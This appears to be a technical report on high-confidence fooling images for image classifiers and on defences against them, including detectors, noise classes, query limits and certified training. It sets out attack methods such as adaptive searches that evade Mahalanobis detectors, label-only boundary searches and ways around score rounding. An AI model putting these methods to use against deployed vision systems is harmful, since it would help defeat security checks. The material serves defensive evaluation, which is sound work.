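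Every search began with noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions and ended as soon as the confidence passed the threshold. If the search changes the images very little, the finished images have nearly the same spread as the starting ones. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of D = 3,072, but the expected estimate from N samples is slightly lower, about D/(1 + D/N), or 3,063 for a million images. The finished images for the standard network had a participation ratio of about 3,060.

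The variances also match. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction, and for standard networks the variances of the finished images formed a narrow peak near 0.1.

The estimate for a standard network therefore mostly describes the starting noise. Starting from photographs would have given a very different estimate, even though the network and the set are the same. The search moves photographs even less than it moves noise, so the finished images would have a participation ratio close to that of the photographs.

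This matters because a wide spread does not guarantee a large set. For example, a set of 3,072 images, each black except for one bright value in a different position, has dimension zero because the images are isolated points, but its participation ratio is 3,071. The neighbour estimate is meant to catch such cases, but it has the same weakness here. If every random start leads to its own nearby pocket of accepted images, the distances between finished images will resemble those between the starts.

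In the strict mathematical sense, dimension cannot distinguish these networks. Confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image above the threshold stays above it after any small enough change. Every non-empty set of accepted images therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust networks. The set of images that people accept as a cat also has all 3,072, because people still see a cat when a photograph has a little static on it. The photographs in the comparison are a sample of what cameras record, not of everything that people would accept as a cat.

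Salvatore and colleagues answer the objection only in part. They checked that the participation ratio levels off as the number of CIFAR-10 samples grows, which addresses sample size but not the starting point of the search. They also repeated the search from photographs, but compared only distances, not dimensions. The match between real and meaningless descriptions for CLIP doesn't answer the objection either, because both searches started from the same kind of noise.

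The comparison between networks is harder to dismiss, because all 18 had the same kind of start, so the start cannot explain why the average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250. However, the ratio could fall this far even if the search removed none of the starting noise. If the search kept all of that noise and added a pattern that varied in only 20 directions, with a variance of 4.8 in each, the total variance would rise by 38%, but the participation ratio would drop to about 249. A search that has to travel further also has more opportunity to change the spread, so dimension and distance are not independent tests of the theory.

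The distances are the firmest result, since they do not depend on any estimate of dimension.

A better test would take a finished image and change it at random many times, keeping only changes that leave the confidence above 90%. If the images still varied in thousands of directions after losing all resemblance to the starting image, the starting image could not explain that variation. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided depending on the spread of the starting images by searching for confident images within random flat slices of the image space. In three dimensions, a random line usually crosses a plane but misses another line, so the number of dimensions a slice needs to hit a set indicates the set's own dimension.

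Fort and colleagues found that networks that performed better and were more robust to corrupted data had higher-dimensional sets. This appears to contradict the later trend, although Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies. Both results may be right, because coping with corrupted pictures differs from resisting changes computed to fool the classifier. Salvatore and colleagues do not cite the earlier result, however. A low dimension is not yet an established sign of a better classifier.

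### Recognisable images from robust networks

Salvatore and colleagues also examined the finished images. They ranked the networks by robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. At a robust accuracy of 43.2%, the images were unrecognisable, and their participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. At 60.0%, a dog and a horse became recognisable, with ratios of 307 and 289. At 71.1%, a horse, a dog and a deer were recognisable, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

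These images are evidence that the trend reflects more than the starting noise. That noise contained no horse, so the horse must have come from the network's gradient. But most classes on the same networks still produced images that looked like noise, and Salvatore and colleagues judged the images by eye. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the images varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance. On ImageNet, robust networks produced textures and parts of objects.

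Adversarial training may produce both lower dimension and robustness by forcing a network to rely on broad patterns that a small change cannot erase, so the correlation doesn't establish that lower dimension causes robustness.

### Which explanations compete

Three of the four explanations fit together easily. Training on photographs does not determine how a network responds to noise. The network's nearly linear parts then produce large scores for noise, and in ReLU networks those scores eventually grow without limit.

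The hidden-feature explanation is also compatible with the linearity explanation. In the example with the faint cat pattern, a linear classifier learns weights that match the pattern because the pattern predicts cats. The attacker then changes the input in the direction of those weights. Linearity explains why many faint changes add up, and the hidden features explain why the weights point in that direction.

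Researchers mainly disagree about whether computed noise contains information about real photographs or only exploits the weaknesses of one network. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features alone cannot explain why the sets of images that robust networks accept are smaller in so many directions at once. Their CLIP result with a meaningless description supports this argument, since no feature can predict a class that has no photographs. But CLIP still maps the meaningless string to a point in its output space, and a mixture of real features might be enough to reach that point.

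Agreement between networks is only weak evidence that they share features, because similar near-linear weights would also cause it. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time when both were wrong. An RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

Applying the relabelling test of Ilyas and colleagues to noise would distinguish between the two views. A researcher would use one network to compute thousands of noise images for each CIFAR-10 class, with equal numbers per class and fresh noise for every image. The researcher would then train a new network of a different design on these images alone, each labelled with its target class, and test it on real photographs. Accuracy well above 10% would mean that the noise carries features that predict real classes. Accuracy near 10% would suggest blind spots in the original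 network, provided the new network had learned to label new noise images of the same kind.

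## Detecting and rejecting noise inputs

Most classifier owners will try a stricter acceptance threshold first because it requires no change to the model. It fails against computed noise because the attacker's search raises the same confidence score that the threshold tests, and continues until the image passes. In the ten-class linear example, each pixel value had to change by 0.143 to reach 90% confidence, 0.221 to reach 99%, and 0.296 to reach 99.9%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99.9% therefore only roughly doubles the change the attacker has to make.

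A high confidence threshold is much worse for genuine inputs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that accepting 95% of genuine ImageNet photographs requires a threshold as low as 38% for both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses AUROC to measure how well confidence separates ordinary pictures from attacked ones on 14 models. AUROC is the chance that a random ordinary picture gets a higher confidence than a random attacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.370 when the attacker could change each pixel value by 2/255, and 0.023 at 8/255, which means the attacked picture had the higher confidence in nearly 98% of pairs at the larger size. The attacked pictures were altered photographs, but a search from noise raises confidence in the same way. A classifier's owner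 could try rejecting images with unusually high confidence, but an attacker who knew this would stop the search at the confidence of a typical photograph.

### Adding a class for noise

The owner can also add a noise class and train the network on examples of it. The attacker can work against this class without changing the search, because the softmax sum includes it and the gradient of the target's log-probability therefore has a term that lowers the noise class's score.

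Suppose the ten-class linear classifier gains an eleventh class for noise, which starts with 99% of the probability and has weights unrelated to the target's. Steps along the target's weights barely change the noise logit. To reach 90% confidence, the target's logit must rise by ln(9 × 999) = 9.10 instead of 4.39, so each pixel value must move by 0.296 instead of 0.143. The noise class roughly doubles the required pixel change but doesn't prevent the attack if the allowed pixel range permits a change that large.

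A real network can learn a better noise class than this. Nguyen and colleagues trained a series of 15 networks on MNIST, the first only on digits. For each later network, they added an eleventh class of images evolved to fool the earlier networks, then evolved new images to fool the new network. The added class grew from 6,000 images to 19,000, nearly a quarter of the training set. The networks' median confidence in the new fooling images was 99.99% for the first network and 99.15% for the last. It fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but each time it was above 97% again for the next network, so a developer who stopped after the fourth could have wrongly concluded that the method was a partial defense.

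The results were better on ImageNet, where Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 evolved images as class 1,001, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and trained a new network for ten days. The median confidence reached by the CPPN search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

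The new network had probably learned to recognise the style of CPPN images. When Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures, it put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. Such a network may also reject genuine drawings in that style, and its resistance to CPPN images is little evidence that it would reject static. The team also retrained only once on ImageNet, so it is not known whether the gain would have lasted.

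Gupta and colleagues applied the same idea to newer networks. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using 10,000 fooling images for training and 2,000 for validation. The table gives the median confidence, in percent, before and after retraining. The pixel search is the extended version.

| Classifier | Search | Before | After | Queries per class, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
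| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81 | 83.97 | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 99.91 | 99.72 | 50,000 and 50,000 |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85 | 97.24 | 50,000 and 150,000 |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.62 | 60.05 | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 79.51 | 2.60 | 50,000 and 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02 | 99.72 | 50,000 and 150,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.48 | 75.42 | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pixels | 99.49 | 99.95 | 50,000 and 50,000 |
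| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61 | 99.99 | 50,000 and 150,000 |

SPOOF, the search that changes one colour value at a time, could make three times as many queries after retraining as before, so its higher scores don't show that retraining made the networks easier to fool. But an attacker who can make the extra queries still succeeds.

Retraining greatly improved only ResNet-50's resistance to the pixel search. The mean confidence after retraining was 16.06%, so at most 18% of the classes can have reached 90%. But Gupta and colleagues tested only SPOOF, not the pixel search, with more queries after retraining. A larger budget had greatly increased the pixel search's median confidence on the original ResNet-50, so a longer search might also fool the retrained network.

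The two studies differ most clearly on AlexNet with the CPPN search, where retraining the whole network cut the median by 76 points and retraining only the last layer cut it by 7. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the earlier layers produce. Retraining only the last layer leaves every image's features unchanged. If a noise image has nearly the same features as a photograph of a lizard, no choice of last-layer weights can separate the two. Full retraining can separate them by changing the features that the earlier layers produce.

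This is the most likely explanation, but the studies also differed in other ways. Half of Nguyen's added images came from the first generation of the search, so they included patterns the search had not yet optimised, and the training ran much longer. Full retraining also failed on MNIST. The results of Gupta and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that a quick repair to the last layer does not work, but weaker evidence against noise classes in general.

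### Using several networks

Fooling several networks at once is harder than fooling one. When the earlier CPPN search targeted the average score of three networks, it reached 90% for only 231 of the 1,000 classes, although its best image scored 100%. The networks were AlexNet, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The first two had only slightly different designs, so a more varied set might have resisted better.

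Averaging is also a lenient way to combine scores. If three networks give an image scores of 100%, 100% and 70%, the average is 90%, so the image passes despite the low third score. Requiring each network to reach 90% would be stricter, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test that rule.

Marshall and colleagues, in their guidance for Microsoft, recommend an alert when classifiers disagree strongly, especially if the inputs come from one user or a small group. This should catch many images made for a single network, since AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same top label to only about a fifth of each other's fooling images. But a rule that the labels must match would also raise many false alarms. AlexNet classified 57.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and GoogLeNet 68.7%, so the two must have given different labels to at least 11.3% of the photographs. Disagreement is therefore a better reason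 to examine an account than to reject a single picture.

### Detectors

A detector gives each input a score that should be higher for genuine inputs than for out-of-distribution ones, and rejects inputs that score below a set value. The owner usually chooses the value so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of genuine inputs, which is the false-alarm rate. Four common scores use different parts of the classifier's output:

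- The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's highest confidence in any class, so this detector is just a confidence threshold.
- The energy score is ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)), where z₁ to zₙ are the logits. Some authors reverse its sign.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, in units of how much genuine features vary in each direction. A smaller distance counts as more genuine.
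- The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the input's features to those of the closest training images. The cosine version compares only the directions of the features, not their lengths.

The energy score can separate some inputs that have the same confidence. In the three-class example from the start of the report, the cat photograph and the first noise image had the same probabilities, but their energy scores are 7.07 and −1.93. An attacker can remove this difference by searching for noise that also raises the target's logit, zₜ, to the level of a real photograph. The energy score equals zₜ − ln pₜ, so at 90% confidence it is only 0.105 above that logit, and the noise gets a normal energy score as well.

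For the Mahalanobis distance, let h be the input's features, μₖ the average features of class k, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together within classes. The distance is

d(x) = min over k of √((h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ))

If genuine features vary by 0.1 in one direction and by 1 in another, a deviation of 1 counts as 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. An image with normal confidence can therefore still stand out because its features combine in an unusual way.

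#### Tests with simple images

Many published detection rates for "noise" come from tests on plain random noise. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for example, used 10,000 images of uniform noise and 10,000 of Gaussian noise, none of them optimised against the model. The Gaussian values had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 before clipping, which set about 62% of them to exactly 0 or 1.

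Simple images are still worth testing, because some detectors fail on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues collected 17 kinds of synthetic image that any good detector should reject, including solid black, white and grey. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images. On a ConvNeXt trained only on the standard ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while the confidence detector accepted none. On a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector rejected all of these images. If a detector accepts a black canvas, SPOOF can start from an image that already passes.

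#### Borji's test with computed changes

Borji tested the detectors on images from the minimum-distance attack, which destroys a photograph while the classifier still labels it correctly. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and each detector had a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The confidence and energy detectors caught none of the attacked images. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of them, even when the change was small. A cosine nearest-neighbour detector caught none at the one distance tested (about 12), so comparing an image with the training images does not necessarily help.

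Tests on ordinary unfamiliar photographs would not have shown this. On pictures of house numbers, the confidence detector caught 53% and the Mahalanobis detector caught 70%, which makes the confidence detector look only somewhat worse.

Borji then simulated an adaptive attacker, one who knows which defence is in place and includes it in the search. The attack minimised

−ln p_y(x′) + λ · d(x′)

where y is the photograph's correct label, x′ the altered image, d the Mahalanobis distance and λ the weight on evading the detector. The table gives percentages for images at a distance of about 12 from the original photographs.

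| λ | Label kept | Caught by Mahalanobis | Caught by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 0 | 34 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

A very small weight was enough to evade the detector completely without making the attack less effective. Keeping the detector's parameters secret would not have helped much, because the same images also evaded a second Mahalanobis detector that Borji fitted to different data. Such detectors estimate the same averages and covariances, so they give similar results.

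Adding a detector on an earlier layer helped only when the attack did not target it. That detector caught 22% of the images made to fool only the detector on the last feature layer, but neither detector caught any when the attack targeted both.

The initial 100% detection rate also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught between 1% and 50% of the images, depending on the size of the change, before the attacker had tried to evade it.

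These images all kept a photograph's original label, so the result needs repeating for noise aimed at a new class. A photograph starts with the right label and normal features, and the attacker only has to preserve both while destroying the picture. An adaptive search from noise usually has to find the target class and normal features at the same time, which may be harder or take more steps.

It may well be possible, though, because the white-box method that Kumano and colleagues used to make their blue "car" already imitates a photograph's features. If an image closely matches a photograph in the layer that a detector uses, the detector can't distinguish them, whatever the pixels look like.

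#### Detectors that cost the attacker something

Evading a detector can weaken the attack. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies models that predict future video frames before choosing an action. The attacker tries to corrupt the predicted frames, and the detector measures how well those frames fit what the model has learned. When the attacker gave more weight to evading this detector, detection fell below chance, but the measured corruption also fell, from 0.279 to 0.064.

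In that system, the attack works partly by moving the frames away from what the model has learned, so changing them to evade the detector undoes the attack. But a fooling example only has to produce a label, and Borji's images show that an unrecognisable picture can have both normal features and a confident label. A noise detector would need to measure something that an image can't imitate without also becoming recognisable, which none of the four scores above does.

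### Limits on the service

An owner can also reduce what the attacker learns from each query. Suppose that a service with 1,000 classes rounds its scores to two decimals, and that the target starts with a confidence of 0.1%. The service reports 0.00 until the true confidence reaches 0.5%. If the other logits stay fixed, moving the confidence from p to q requires a rise in the target's logit of

ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

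| True confidence at the start | Confidence at which the reported score rises | Rise in logit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.61 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 0.054 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.020 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.057 |

In the linear example, changing one pixel value can raise the logit by at most 0.01. SPOOF's results give a rough idea of the typical gain on a real network. If a ResNet-50 class starts at 0.1% and ends at the median of 98.02%, its logit must rise by about 10.8 relative to the others. SPOOF changed about 630 pixels, so the average gain was 0.017 per pixel. The first visible rise would take about 94 such changes at once.

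SPOOF keeps a change only if the reported score rises. Rounding the score would usually hide the small gain from a single helpful pixel, so SPOOF would discard each such change and make no progress. Rounding should therefore stop this search for most classes, unless a single pixel has a far larger effect than average. Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

An attacker can get around rounding by finding a better start image. If a striped or drawn pattern already gives the target class a score of 10%, a few typical pixel changes together can produce a visible rise. With only ten classes, a start image may reach 10% without any search. Rounding is therefore a much better defence for a classifier with many classes than for one with few.

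#### Searches that need only the label

Even if a classifier withholds its scores, an attacker can still use the label it returns. The attacker mixes a photograph of the target class with an image of static in different proportions, and repeatedly halves the interval between a mixture that gets the target label and one that doesn't. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then tries small random changes to the mixture and keeps those that bring it closer to the static without losing the target label.

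Many of the decision-based attacks mentioned earlier use this principle. A service that returns no label may still reveal whether it accepted the input, for example by opening a door, and the attacker can search for the acceptance threshold in the same way. The finished image may retain traces of the photograph, so the tester still has to show it to people.

#### Query limits and transfer

Searching for one class with SPOOF's budget of 50,000 queries takes about 14 hours at one query per second. A limit of 100 queries a day would extend the search to 500 days, although an attacker with many accounts could divide the work. The classifier's owner can also look for a series of queries in which each image differs from the last accepted one by a single colour value.

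Neither rounding nor query limits stop an attacker who makes the images on a substitute model. Marshall and colleagues warn that such an attacker can probe offline and leave no visible traffic. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 6.1% rate of high-confidence transfer between two ImageNet networks of the same design. At that rate, an attacker would need to submit about 16 images on average to get one through, which almost any usable query limit allows. An attacker who doesn't know the design would probably need more.

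### The checks that Microsoft recommends

Marshall and colleagues recommend two checks from the research literature for noise inputs. Later evidence supports neither as a defence against noise.

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2017) proposed the nearest-neighbour check in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*. They argue that an adversarially trained network's confidence can distinguish right predictions from wrong ones near a point drawn from the training distribution. Their method, Highly Confident Near Neighbor, combines this confidence with a search around the input. It may help with a slightly altered photograph, because the network is likely to predict the correct label with high confidence at a nearby point.

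The argument doesn't apply to noise, which lies far from the training data and has no correct label for the search to recover. The attacker has also raised the classifier's confidence that the image belongs to the target class, so a search nearby is likely to find that class again. Salvatore and colleagues reached 90% confidence from noise even on adversarially trained networks, which classify real photographs with only 60% to 70% confidence. A check that favors higher confidence would rank those noise images above the photographs.

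The attribution check examines which parts of the image were responsible for the label. According to Marshall and colleagues, the research behind it found that masking a few of the most important features changes the classifier's decision on an adversarial example but not on a natural input. They argue that an attacker would have to fool both the classifier and the check.

Noise made with gradients may pass this check even if the attacker doesn't design it to, because its effect is spread over many pixels. In the linear example, every pixel value contributes equally to the gain of 4.39, so resetting the 31 most important values, or 1% of the image, would lower the confidence only from 90% to 89.6%. Images with repeated patterns can also pass, since removing some copies from Nguyen's CPPN images usually lowered confidence only slightly. The check might work better against images with only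 five altered pixels, where masking one or two could remove most of the effect. These are predictions from how the images work and would need to be tested on a real network.

Marshall and colleagues also recommend feature squeezing, though for altered inputs rather than noise. The system simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of colours, and treats a large change in the classifier's output as a warning. Borji's tests of two other transformations suggest that an attacker can make images that still fool the classifier after this kind of processing. The same-label attack succeeded 99% of the time with JPEG compression and every time with random resizing. On unaltered pictures that the undefended network had labelled correctly, accuracy fell to 78% with JPEG compression and 85% with random resizing.

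### How to test a defended classifier

A tester should attack the whole system, including any preprocessing, noise class and detector. An attempt succeeds only if the system accepts the image as the target class.

1. **Attack without knowledge of the defence.** Run the search against the bare classifier, then submit the finished images to the defended system. Include plain noise and solid black, white and grey images as controls. A failure here means that the defence doesn't stop even an attacker who ignores it. A good result says little about one who doesn't, as Borji's fall from 100% detection to 0% shows.

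2. **Attack with knowledge of it.** Add the detector's score to the search. For the Mahalanobis distance, each step can follow

   ∇ln pₜ / ‖∇ln pₜ‖ − λ · ∇d / ‖∇d‖

*TriScore* (2026) proposes a detector built from three scores. It uses this kind of rescaling so that λ controls the balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector, whatever units the two scores have. The paper also checks that the attacked version of the detector gives the same scores on clean data as the deployed one. Without this check, the search may find inputs that evade a faulty copy but not the real detector.

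The tester should try many values of λ and report the one that gives the highest attack success rate. In Borji's test, the rate was 11% at λ = 1 and 100% at λ = 0.001, so a tester who tried only λ = 1 might have called the defence strong.

3. **Raise the budget.** Increase the number of steps or queries until the success rate stops rising, and report the whole curve. Gupta and colleagues tripled SPOOF's budget on the retrained networks because its confidence was still increasing at 50,000 queries. A defence that only delays the attack may still be useful if the service can enforce a limit below the number of queries the attack needs.

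4. **Report false alarms on genuine inputs.** Measure them on genuine pictures that played no part in training the classifier, fitting the detector or setting its threshold. Borji found that one version of the Mahalanobis detector, with a separate covariance for each class, seemed to catch every adaptive attack. Its threshold came from the same pictures used to fit it, and on new pictures it wrongly rejected 77%. Once Borji corrected the threshold, the adaptive attack evaded this detector completely.

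At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a service that receives 100,000 genuine pictures a day will reject 5,000 of them. If it also receives ten fooling images and catches them all, only about one rejection in 500 will be an attack, which is too few to justify having staff review every rejection by hand.

An attacker may cause false alarms on purpose. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make foreign inputs look genuine from attacks that make genuine inputs look foreign. If rejecting an input locks a door or stops a vehicle, the tester should also run the second kind, altering genuine pictures to lower the detector's score until the system rejects them.

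## Training for low confidence on noise, and proving it

Instead of using a detector to catch the classifier's confident errors afterwards, the owner can train the classifier to assign low confidence to noise. Adding a fixed set of noise images to the training data fails, as adding a noise class does, because the attacker searches for images that the set left out. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their training data. As a remedy, they ran the attacker's search during training and penalised high confidence on the images it found.

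### The ACET loss

Their method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), minimises

mean of −ln p_y(x) + λ · mean of [max over u of ln p_top(u)]

The first mean is over training pictures x with correct labels y, and the second is over noise images z. The maximum is over every image u whose pixel values are each within ε of the corresponding values in z.

- The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability.
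- p_top(u) is the network's highest probability for any class. With ten classes, its logarithm is −0.01 at 99% confidence and −2.30 when all classes are equal, which is the lowest possible value. Because the term covers whichever class is highest, a low value limits the confidence in every target class at once.
- The maximum is the attacker's search. Hein and colleagues approximated it with 40 gradient steps of 0.0075, just enough to move a pixel value by the full ε of 0.3.
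- λ sets the weight of the noise. They used 1, so half of each training batch was noise.

Half of the noise images were training pictures with their pixels shuffled, and half were uniform noise. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds and stretched their contrast. They also trained networks on the same noise without the search. The table gives the average top confidence, in percent, on noise found by a 200-step search within the same limit of 0.3.

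| Training data | Ordinary training | Noise, no search | ACET | Test error, ordinary | Test error, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| SVHN | 100 | 94.6 | 10.1 | 3.53 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 98.5 | 11.2 | 8.87 | 8.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 98.5 | 1.3 | 31.97 | 32.24 |

Including the search in training matters on every dataset except MNIST. On CIFAR-10, training on noise without the search brought confidence in fresh plain noise down to 10%, the lowest possible value, but a search starting from that noise raised it to 98.5%. With a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 pictures, the ACET network accepted 0.8% of the computed noise images, while the ordinary network accepted all of them. The loss of accuracy was negligible.

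This test used the same noise generator and the same limit as the training. On noise that Hein and colleagues had scaled up and clipped, the ACET network trained on SVHN still gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of the images, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 did so for 3.4%. The training also did not lower confidence on all unfamiliar photographs. On CIFAR-100 pictures, the CIFAR-10 network's average top confidence was 76.4% with or without ACET.

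### Adding adversarial training

ACET protects only the surroundings of the noise images. RATIO, a method that Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, proposed, also protects the surroundings of the training pictures:

mean of [max over u near x of −ln p_y(u)] + λ · mean of [max over u near z of −(ln p₁(u) + … + ln pₙ(u))/n]

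The first term is ordinary adversarial training, which penalises the worst small change to a labelled picture. The second is smallest when all n classes are equally probable, as in ACET. Augustin and colleagues used a large collection of unrelated photographs for z instead of noise, so their tests on noise show whether the training generalises.

They measured nearness by straight-line distance. The limit for unfamiliar images was 1 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.018 per pixel value, or 4.6 brightness levels. The table's last two columns give the AUROC, in percent, for telling genuine pictures from noise by the classifier's confidence. Robust accuracy is for changes of up to 0.5 in straight-line distance.

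| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Plain uniform noise | Computed from that noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 9.4 |
| Unfamiliar photographs, no search | 96.4 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training, released model | 90.8 | 69.3 | 46.1 | 20.7 |
| Adversarial training, own model | 90.8 | 70.4 | 83.2 | 62.0 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| RATIO | 93.5 | 70.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
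| JEM-0 | 92.8 | 40.5 | 11.8 | 2.5 |

RATIO nearly matches ACET on noise and is much more robust on real images, but its accuracy is 2.7 points lower than with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 it was about 7 points lower.

RATIO was also easier to train than ACET. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ACET repeatedly produced a network that gave even genuine pictures about 10% confidence, making it useless as a classifier. Augustin and colleagues switched to a smaller network, and on CIFAR-100 they could not train a usable ACET model. The search during training had become too weak to find the confident images that ACET was supposed to penalise.

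Both methods also made the networks underconfident on genuine photographs, because half of the training images had no correct class. Augustin and colleagues corrected RATIO by dividing its logits by 0.43, which makes the gaps between logits 2.3 times as large on both photographs and noise. The classifier's owner therefore has to choose the acceptance threshold after this correction.

### When the attack finds nothing

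A failed search against such a network is weak evidence that no confident image exists, because the training pushes the network to give the same output everywhere around a noise image. If every ReLU in one layer gets a negative input, the gradient is exactly zero and the search doesn't move, even if a confident image lies elsewhere within the limit.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, dealt with this by combining several gradient attacks with a query-based one. They started the attacks from different points, including a version of the image moved towards grey. These attacks broke published models trained with ACET and with ATOM, a related method that selects difficult unfamiliar images for training.

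They then retrained both methods on photographs from OpenImages, a public collection, and tested them on smoothed noise. When the attacker could change each pixel value by only 0.01, AUROC fell from 99.9% to 40.2% for the ACET network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 99.5% to 73.2% for ATOM. The ACET result shows that the method's protection depends heavily on the images used in training, and that the original 2018 figures cover only one attack on one kind of noise. It does not directly refute those figures, because this ACET network, unlike the original, had no noise in its training data.

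### Interval bounds

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every image within a stated distance of a given noise image, including images that no attack has found. The methods below compute it by interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

Take one unit with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, each uncertain by 0.1, and weights 2 and −1. The first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is largest when the first input is high and the second is low, because the second weight is negative:

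- highest output: 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1
- lowest output: 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5

A ReLU leaves this range unchanged, since both ends are positive. It would turn a range from −0.4 to 0.3 into one from 0 to 0.3. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the calculation continues up to the logits. The whole calculation needs only about twice the computation of an ordinary run.

The limits are always valid but can be much too wide. Suppose a second unit has the same inputs and weights. The two outputs are always equal, so their difference is zero, but subtracting the ranges allows any difference from −0.6 to 0.6 because it ignores that both outputs depend on the same pixels. The excess width tends to grow from layer to layer, so the method works best on shallow networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

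### GOOD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, built such training into a method called GOOD. For each unfamiliar training image, they computed an upper limit on how far each logit could exceed each other logit within the permitted distance, and penalised the largest limit. In the last layer, they subtracted one class's weights from the other's before applying the ranges, which avoids the error in the example above at that layer.

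Limits on the logit gaps give a limit on confidence. If a ten-class network has no gap larger than 1 anywhere within the distance, its confidence in any class is at most

1 / (1 + 9 exp(−1)) = 23.2%

The training images were again unrelated photographs. The table gives the AUROC for uniform noise, in percent, when GOOD applied its penalty to all of these photographs. "Under attack" is the AUROC of an ordinary network of the same design when attacked by a search, and "guaranteed" is the lowest AUROC GOOD could have under any attack within the limit.

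| Training data | Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary, under attack | GOOD, guaranteed | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 36.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 57.9 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 56.4 | 99.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 |

These figures also limit the share of noise images that the classifier can accept. Suppose its owner sets the confidence threshold to accept 95% of genuine pictures. Any noise image that passes has higher confidence than the 5% of genuine pictures that are rejected, so if a share F of the noise images pass, the AUROC is at most 1 − 0.05F. A guaranteed AUROC of 99.8% therefore means that at most about 4% of the tested noise images can pass, and 99.0% means at most about 20%.

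In the accuracy column, GOOD matches the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 only because both have the same simple design. Meinke and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that reached 95.0%, while GOOD fell to about 87% when they retrained it with OpenImages. On CIFAR-100, their GOOD networks stayed below 25% accuracy.

GOOD was also worse than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at rejecting unaltered photographs of unfamiliar things, with an AUROC of 70.0% on CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 84.3%. Some of the training photographs meant to be unfamiliar showed CIFAR-10 classes, so the penalty lowered confidence in genuine pictures too. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the guarantee to only the easiest 80% of each batch, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose to 85.6%, but the guaranteed AUROC on uniform noise fell to 95.3%.

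### ProoD

Meinke and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two networks. An ordinary classifier of any design gives class probabilities q. A small second network, the discriminator, gives the probability d that the image belongs to the kind of data the classifier knows. The system, called ProoD, reports

pₖ = d · qₖ + (1 − d)/n

If d is near zero, every class gets about 1/n, whatever the classifier's output. Since qₖ can't exceed 1, the confidence is never more than

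d + (1 − d)/n

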